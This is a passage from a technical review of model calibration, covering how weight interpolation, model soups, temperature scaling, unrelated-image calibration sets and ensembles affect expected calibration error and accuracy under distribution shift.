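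In a few cases, ECE is lowest between the base and fine-tuned models. For Gemma-3-27B on BBH, it falls from 4.9% at the base model to 1.5% at α = 0.1, then rises to 7.5% at α = 0.3. Two possible explanations don't involve flatness. The base model may be slightly underconfident, so that a small increase in confidence corrects it and a larger one overshoots. Or it may be overconfident, in which case the 2.4-point rise in accuracy from the base model to α = 0.1 could account for much of the initial improvement.

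### When the base model is no better calibrated

Interpolation moves a model towards its base, so it can restore calibration only where fine-tuning has damaged it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, provide several cases in which there was little damage to undo. They fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method that works as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem in a training set, here the mathematics collection MATH.
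2. A program checks the final answers and discards the wrong solutions.
3. Fine-tuning continues on the correct solutions, and the resulting model starts the next round. Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds.

A written solution has no short list of options whose probabilities could serve as confidence. They therefore asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no":

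confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This measures how the model rates a finished answer, which can differ from the probability it assigned to that answer while generating it. The table shows ECE on MATH test problems before and after fine-tuning, and for the mixture that Yeom and colleagues selected for its accuracy and calibration.

| Model | Base | After STaR | Selected mixture | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
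| Llama-3-1B | 84.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-3B | 37.6% | 38.2% | 37.7% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 49.4% | 49.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 9.3% | 27.3% | 24.0% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 19.6% | 17.9% | 19.0% | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning made calibration much worse only for Qwen-3-4B. The Llama-3-8B base model was already miscalibrated by nearly 50 points, so interpolating towards it could not help. Fine-tuning slightly improved Qwen-3-8B's calibration, and interpolation undid most of that improvement.

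For Qwen-3-4B, interpolation can restore more calibration than the selected mixture does. As α goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, ECE rises fairly smoothly, from 9.3% to 10.2%, 14.3%, 19.1%, 24.0% and 27.3%. At α = 0.2, interpolation removes 95% of the increase in ECE, but the model loses 1.4 of the 2.5 points of accuracy it gained from STaR.

The yes-or-no measure is probably not the reason for the weak results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a similar measure, asking models whether a given answer was true, and found that post-training worsened calibration in all six models they tested. For Gemma-3-27B, ECE rose from 4.3% to 24.0% even without the chat template. STaR is a much milder intervention than full post-training, and it changed self-assessments very little in most of the models trained with it.

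Yeom and colleagues also interpolated models trained with their own method, EpiCaR, which teaches a model both to write correct solutions and to judge whether its solutions are correct. Llama-3-3B's ECE fell from 37.6% to 10.8% with this training. The selected mixture, at α = 0.8, had an ECE of 16.7%, so interpolating towards the base undid some of that improvement.

With EpiCaR, models in the middle of the path could also be better or worse calibrated than those at both ends. Qwen-3-8B had an ECE of 19.6% at the base, 11.2% at α = 0.6 and 13.1% after full training. Qwen-3-4B had 9.3% at the base, 17.6% at α = 0.8 and 13.7% after full training. A mixture of two fairly well-calibrated models is therefore not necessarily well calibrated, as the results for one CLIP fine-tuning method also showed.

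Khan, R and P (2026) provide a still clearer counterexample in *Altair-Nidhogg*. They studied Laya, a small model with 421 million parameters that never writes text, but reads a question with its answer options and gives each option a probability. They fine-tuned the released version on generated examples, such as customer-support tickets to classify, and interpolated between the released and fine-tuned weights. The test questions were new but resembled the training data.

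| α | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% | 29.6% |
| 0.1 | 79.1% | 31.2% |
| 0.3 | 85.1% | 26.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.7 | 91.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 91.5% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 92.6% | 4.0% |

Here the released model is the badly calibrated one, and interpolating halfway back to it quadruples the fine-tuned model's ECE. Part of the increase may arise because Khan and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's stored temperature throughout, and it may not suit the released weights. Reusing that temperature does, however, match what happens when someone merges a model and deploys it without recalibration.

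The same study compares weight and output averaging for four Laya models, each fine-tuned with extra data for a particular skill.

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four models | 93.0% | 3.8% |
| Weights averaged | 94.3% | 2.6% |
| Probabilities averaged | 94.6% | 1.5% |
| Logits averaged | 94.9% | 2.2% |

All three averages have lower ECE than the single models. For the weight average, the 1.3-point gain in accuracy could explain the whole 1.2-point drop in ECE. Averaging probabilities reduced ECE by more than it raised accuracy, as it did in the comparison by Kiss and colleagues. But these differences are small. Two training runs by Khan and colleagues that differed only in random seed had ECEs 3.6 points apart.

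### Are these tests of distribution shift?

Exam questions are unlike most post-training conversations, so MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH probably involve some distribution shift for an instruct model. The size of the shift is unclear because post-training may well include science questions, mathematics problems and even multiple-choice tests, and developers rarely publish their full data mixture.

Hu and colleagues show that interpolation reduces overconfidence on difficult benchmarks, but they do not test whether it reduces overconfidence more on unfamiliar material than on familiar material. Without that comparison, their results cannot show that interpolation helps because of distribution shift. A study could make the comparison by holding back some post-training questions that have checkable answers, then testing the base model, the instruct model and their mixtures on those questions and on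 unfamiliar ones.

The study by Yeom and colleagues has the opposite gap, because it tested mixtures only in-distribution, on MATH, which also supplied the training problems. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to test models under shift after training on MATH, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, to test another domain. Neither set of results includes a mixture, but they show whether the base model would be a good one to return to.

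| ECE | Base | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 32.9% | 33.8% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3-4B | 36.4% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3-8B | 21.5% | 21.5% | 36.4% |
| MBPP, Llama-3-8B, after temperature scaling | 39.8% | 39.0% | 11.3% |
| MBPP, Qwen-3-8B, after temperature scaling | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.9% |

Qwen-3-4B's base model was much better calibrated than its STaR model on MATH, with an ECE of 9.3% compared with 27.3%, but much worse on GSM8K, where its ECE was 36%. The base model answered 85% of GSM8K questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 15 points of that ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. STaR left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86%, so its better calibration must come mainly from a change in confidence. An α chosen on MATH to reduce overconfidence could therefore worsen this model's underconfidence on GSM8K.

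## Can the remaining overconfidence be corrected?

Temperature scaling takes the least compute of any remedy for a weight-averaged network that is still overconfident. It usually removes most of the miscalibration on data like the training set, but often leaves much of it under distribution shift. No one appears to have published a comparison of a temperature-scaled soup with an ensemble under shift, though the closest evidence favours the ensemble.

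### Why one temperature can fail under shift

Suppose a network sorts images into two classes. On familiar images it gives every answer log-odds of 4 and is right 88% of the time. On shifted images it gives log-odds of 3 and is right 65% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 2 | Confidence, T = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 88% | 98% | 88% | 70% |
| Shifted images | 65% | 95% | 82% | 65% |

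A developer with only familiar images would choose T = 2, which calibrates the network exactly on those images. On the shifted images, the same temperature reduces overconfidence from 30 points to 17. Some overconfidence remains because the shift lowered the network's log-odds by only a quarter, while the log-odds corresponding to its accuracy fell by more than two-thirds, from 2 (88% accuracy) to 0.62 (65%). A temperature of 4.8 would correct the overconfidence on shifted images but make the network underconfident by 18 points on familiar ones.

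The same thing can happen within a single test set. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the test images by their distance from the nearest training image, measured in features learned without labels. Overconfidence grew with distance, however much mixup they had used in training.

In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues chose temperatures for networks on 14 datasets so that mean confidence matched accuracy on 500 familiar examples. Ordinarily trained or fine-tuned networks then had an average ECE of 1.6% on familiar test data and 11.3% under shift. The effect of the temperature varied widely:

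| Shifted test data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| STL-10, after training on CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Entity-30, new subcategories of each class | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Landcover, satellite data from Africa | 24.7% | 16.4% |
| CelebA, faces with hats | 7.6% | 11.5% |

On iWildCam, scaling with a single temperature corrected nearly all of the remaining overconfidence. On CelebA, it made the overconfidence worse because it raised confidence. The network was right about 74.5% of the time on faces with hats, but its mean confidence on them, which was at most 82% before scaling, rose to 85.5% afterwards. The network must have been underconfident on familiar faces, and correcting that made it more overconfident on faces with hats.

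### Does a soup with a temperature match an ensemble?

Wortsman and colleagues fitted temperatures to soups, but not to answer this question. In their comparison of 21 pairs of models, they chose each temperature using the test labels. They also fitted a temperature as part of a "learned soup", described below, but reported only the soup's accuracy.

In the closest test, Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG had a lower ECE on STL-10 than SWA with temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues likewise found that ensembles had a lower ECE than temperature-scaled single networks on distorted images.

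Neither study used soups of fine-tuned models, and a soup may start with better accuracy under shift than its members. But temperature scaling a soup still applies the same correction to every image, regardless of how much its members would have disagreed about that image.

Correction looks more promising on in-distribution data. Temperature scaling worked well on Morales-Brotons and colleagues' EMA networks, so a temperature-scaled soup could plausibly match an ensemble there.

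### Adding unrelated images

A developer who has no shifted examples can still choose a more cautious temperature. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, tests a simple way to do this as part of a study of 420 networks and eight datasets with natural shifts. Two of the datasets contain new subcategories of familiar classes, such as bears of other species. A third has camera-trap images from new places, and a fourth, DomainNet, takes networks trained on photographs and tests them on sketches, paintings and other kinds of picture. The other four are medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retinal images from different sources, and tissue slides stained differently.

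They compared ten post-hoc methods, which adjust the probabilities of a trained network. These include temperature scaling, isotonic regression (which fits a flexible rising curve from confidence to accuracy) and energy-based scaling, which gives each image its own temperature according to the overall size of its logits. Energy-based scaling normally uses some images unrelated to the task. To find out whether the method or the extra images made the difference, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same images to the simpler methods. For temperature scaling, this works as follows:

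1. Collect the usual labelled, familiar images for fitting the temperature.
2. Add about a tenth as many unrelated images. They used photographs of textures for every dataset, including the medical ones.
3. Label each unrelated image with equal probabilities for all classes.
4. Choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the combined set.

The texture photographs improved calibration under shift for every dataset and training method. Temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as energy-based scaling, and when all the methods used them, their results did not differ significantly. Another technique adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features are from familiar ones. It helped on mammograms but had little or no effect on several datasets and sometimes did harm.

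Adding unrelated images labelled with equal probabilities helps temperature scaling under shift because the loss on such images always falls as the temperature rises, so they can only raise the fitted temperature. In the two-class example, suppose the network gives log-odds of 3 to the unrelated images too. Adding one of them for every ten familiar images raises the fitted temperature from 2 to about 2.2. Confidence then falls from 82% to 80% on shifted images, where accuracy is 65%, but it also falls from 88% to 86% on familiar images, where accuracy is 88%. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight datasets, where the methods that did best under shift sometimes had a much higher ECE on familiar images.

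In the same study, networks fine-tuned from foundation models such as CLIP and the image network DINOv2 were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever post-hoc method was used. A network with DINOv2's design did worse when trained from scratch, so size does not explain the difference. Calibrating with unrelated images helped the fine-tuned networks too, and temperature scaling with those images gave the lowest average ECE across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight datasets.

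Without post-hoc correction, the networks that were best calibrated under shift were usually those trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions. After post-hoc correction, however, the choice of training loss made no consistent difference.

Roschewitz and colleagues did not test soups, but their advice for single networks probably carries over, because a soup of fine-tuned models is a single network derived from pretrained weights. Following it would mean fitting a temperature to the finished soup on calibration data that includes some unrelated images. The best proportion of unrelated images could differ for soups, because averaging weights changes the scale of the logits.

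### Calibrate before or after ensembling?

The advice is different for ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues combined random groups of three networks from their collection. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever post-hoc method was used. Calibrating the members before averaging worked better under shift, but averaging first worked better on familiar images for five datasets. Calibrating with unrelated images often made the ensembles' calibration worse, both under shift and on familiar data. Averaging already lowers confidence, so a more cautious temperature for each member may lower it too far.

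Rahaman and Thiery recommend the opposite order, which they call Pool-Then-Calibrate. They average the members' probabilities first, then fit one temperature to the result. On CIFAR-100, this gave an ECE of 3.4%, compared with 13.2% when they calibrated the members first. It worked about as well to fit one shared temperature to the members that minimized the loss of their average. This left each member slightly overconfident, which offset the drop in confidence from averaging.

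Which of the two recommendations works better depends on how much overconfidence the shift adds. Suppose that calibrating the members first leaves the ensemble underconfident by u points on familiar data, and that a shift then adds s points of overconfidence. The ensemble's calibration error is then |s − u| points. If the developer calibrates the ensemble itself instead, the error is zero on familiar data and about s points after the shift. Calibrating the members first is therefore better when s is more than half of u. If the 13.2% in the CIFAR-100 experiment is nearly all underconfidence, a shift would have to add about 7 points of overconfidence before calibrating the members first was better.

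Rahaman and Thiery's settings also made u large. They mostly used 30 networks, compared with three for Roschewitz and colleagues, and trained them with mixup on very few images. This training often made the individual networks underconfident before they were combined.

Their one calibration test under shift fits this explanation. They trained an ensemble on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup and tested it on images with added noise. Pool-Then-Calibrate reduced its ECE from 15.1% to 1.7%. A similar ensemble had an ECE of 13.9% on clean images, so the noise had barely changed the size of the error, and a temperature fitted on clean images still suited the noisy ones. They did not report results for calibrating the members first in this test.

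For a soup, as noted earlier, the order hardly matters if the members need similar temperatures.

### Averaging the outputs of two different networks

Kumar and colleagues combine pairs of networks by their outputs instead of interpolating their weights. One network in each pair is a "standard" model, which is more accurate on familiar data, and the other is a "robust" model, which is more accurate under shift. For ImageNet, these are a fine-tuned CLIP model and zero-shot CLIP. The method has two steps:

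1. Fit a separate temperature to each network on familiar data.
2. Average their probabilities with equal shares.

The temperatures prevent one overconfident network from dominating the average, the problem that Lin and colleagues found with interpolation.

Kumar and colleagues also prove when this should work, for a simplified version that adds logits. Suppose the classes are equally common, both networks are calibrated, and their outputs are independent given the true class. Then adding their logits gives the most accurate prediction possible from their outputs. If a shift removes the misleading features that the standard model relies on, or weakens both networks' evidence equally, the combination is at least as accurate as either network. If those features point to the wrong class after the shift, the combination's accuracy is between those of the two networks.

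The experiments agreed. Over 11 natural shifts, accuracy was as follows:

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble of the two | 90.3% | 74.5% |

On three datasets built so that misleading features point to the wrong label, as when a landbird is photographed over water, the ensemble's accuracy under shift was between that of the two models. Over all 14 datasets, leaving out the temperatures lowered shifted accuracy from 74.7% to 73.1%. Choosing the shares for the best accuracy on familiar data lowered it further, to 72.1%. For the CLIP pair, choosing the shares this way when averaging logits raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 82.7% but cut ImageNet-R accuracy from 73.1% to 64.7%. Choosing α for a weight interpolation on familiar data alone carries the same risk.

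Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration of the separate networks but not of the ensemble. The ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of the two networks, so their figures still give an upper limit for it.

| Test data | Mean confidence, standard and robust | Highest possible ensemble confidence | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 82.1% and 68.1% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
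| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 68.9% and 92.6% | 80.8% | 86.1% |
| Landcover, Africa | 72.0% and 66.0% | 69.0% | 60.8% |
| Entity-30, new subcategories | 76.1% and 77.5% | 76.8% | 64.7% |

On ImageNet, the ensemble must have been underconfident by at least 7 points, and on DomainNet by at least 5. On the other two, it could still have been overconfident, by up to 8 and 12 points respectively. The method reliably improves accuracy, but someone who needs accurate probabilities would have to check the calibration of the ensemble itself.

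An ensemble of this kind can combine networks with different architectures, which weight interpolation cannot do, but it takes two forward passes instead of one. A developer could also use a soup in place of the fine-tuned model in the ensemble. Wortsman and colleagues tried the one-pass equivalent, interpolating soups with their pretrained weights, and accuracy under shift rose further. They did not measure the mixtures' calibration.

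### Choosing a soup by its loss

The greedy recipe selects models by accuracy. Log loss also penalizes bad probabilities, so it seems a natural replacement, but it can reward a model for something that a temperature would fix anyway. Consider two models with two classes and constant confidence:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 95% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
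| Model B | 78% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.53 |

B has a lower loss than A before temperature scaling but a higher loss after it. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) finds that temperature scaling, SWA and ensembling can each change which model looks better. It recommends tracking loss after temperature scaling and choosing checkpoints by their performance after all planned adjustments, especially when the training labels are noisy.

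The learned soup applies a similar idea to separately fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues chose the share αᵢ of each model, together with an inverse temperature β, to minimize

Σ log loss of softmax(β × f(x, α₁θ₁ + … + αₖθₖ))

over the held-out images. The shares are positive and add up to one. Since β corrects the overall level of confidence, the shares can improve the loss only in other ways. In a second version, each layer had its own set of shares.

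| CLIP soup | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Learned | 80.89% | 51.07% |
| Learned, by layer | 81.37% | 50.87% |

Choosing by loss therefore barely reduced accuracy. Its effect on calibration is unknown, and any improvement on ImageNet might not carry over to shifted data, because the held-out images contained no shift. Fitting the shares in a learned soup also requires holding every candidate model in memory, which is hard with large networks.

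### Small ensembles of averaged models

If one soup is overconfident and an ensemble of 20 models takes too much compute, a developer could make several soups and average their outputs. *Post-Hoc Reversal* recommends a version of this when several training runs are available, which is to apply SWA to each run, ensemble the results, and then fit a temperature. Onal and colleagues' results for ensembles of SWA language models support the ensembling step.

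Soups from the same pretrained network may be less useful as ensemble members. To first order, a soup's output is the average of its models' outputs. If those outputs vary independently around a common mean, the variance between soups of m models is 1/m of that between single models. Four soups of five models each would then have a fifth of the variance of four single models, so averaging their probabilities would lower confidence correspondingly less. Making each soup from a different pretrained network should preserve more disagreement. No one seems to have tested either design for calibration under shift.

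Distillation is another way to get from an ensemble to one network. It trains a new network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities, so the network could also learn the ensemble's lower confidence. Wortsman and colleagues distilled an ensemble of three CLIP models and compared accuracy:

| | ImageNet | Five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three | 80.19% | 46.33% |
| Distilled network | 79.79% | 45.63% |
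| Soup of the same three | 80.24% | 47.97% |

The soup was more accurate and took much less compute to make. Distillation had to run all three models at every training step because random changes to the images made stored predictions unusable.

### What each remedy costs

The remedies differ in how many networks they run and what data they need. None of those below needs labelled examples of the shift.

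| Remedy | Forward passes per input | Data for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Soup with a temperature | 1 | A few hundred labelled familiar examples |
| The same, with unrelated images | 1 | About a tenth as many unlabelled images in addition |
| Learned soup | 1 | A larger labelled set (2% of ImageNet's training images) |
| Calibrated standard and robust pair | 2 | 500 labelled familiar examples |
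| Ensemble of k models or soups | k | A few hundred labelled familiar examples |

Fitting a temperature takes little data because it is a single parameter. Rahaman and Thiery used 50 to 500 images. With 50, the ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across validation sets. Fitting the temperature on the training images did not work. If a developer can label even a few hundred examples of the shifted data, the best use of them is probably to fit the temperature, since this removes the mismatch in the two-class example.

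Ensembles can also need less computation than the table implies. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, matched the accuracy of a large image network, EfficientNet-B7, with an ensemble of two smaller networks that needed 20.5 billion operations per image instead of 37 billion. They saved more with cascades. A cascade runs one network and stops if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it runs the next network and averages the logits so far. One cascade matched B7's accuracy with 5.4 times less computation on average.

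Under distribution shift, however, stopping the cascade early may worsen calibration. If the first network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, the cascade stops without running the other networks, whose predictions might have differed. Wang and colleagues chose their thresholds on held-out familiar images and found that their networks were often slightly underconfident, so their results do not cover this case. A developer who wants an ensemble's lower confidence on unfamiliar data may have to run all its members on every input.
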